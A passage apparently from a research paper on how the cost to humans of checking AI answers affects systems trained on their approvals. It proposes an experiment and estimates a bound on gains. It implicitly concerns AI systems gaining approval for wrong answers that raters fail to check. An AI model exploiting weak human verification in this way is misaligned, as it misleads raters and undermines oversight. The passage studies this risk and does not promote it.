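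None of these experiments varies the effort needed to check answers while a system trains on the resulting approvals. Wen and colleagues changed the system but didn't test whether making checks easier had an effect. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy one another's checking habits. In the simulation, easier verification doesn't reduce the harm from misplaced reliance when colleagues can see each other using AI output without checking it. However, the simulation keeps the quality of the AI fixed.

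One could run the missing experiment by training two copies of a system, one on ratings from people who have to search whole articles and the other on ratings from people who get the relevant paragraphs. Suppose that checks were perfect, that 30 percent of answers were right, and that searching an article corresponded to c = 0.4. If the paragraphs saved as much time as Irons and colleagues found, c would fall to 0.29 and the limit on the system's gain would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. A more telling comparison would have new raters judge both copies' answers without checking. If the models' account of deterrence is correct, these raters should accept fewer wrong answers from the copy whose original raters had the paragraphs.
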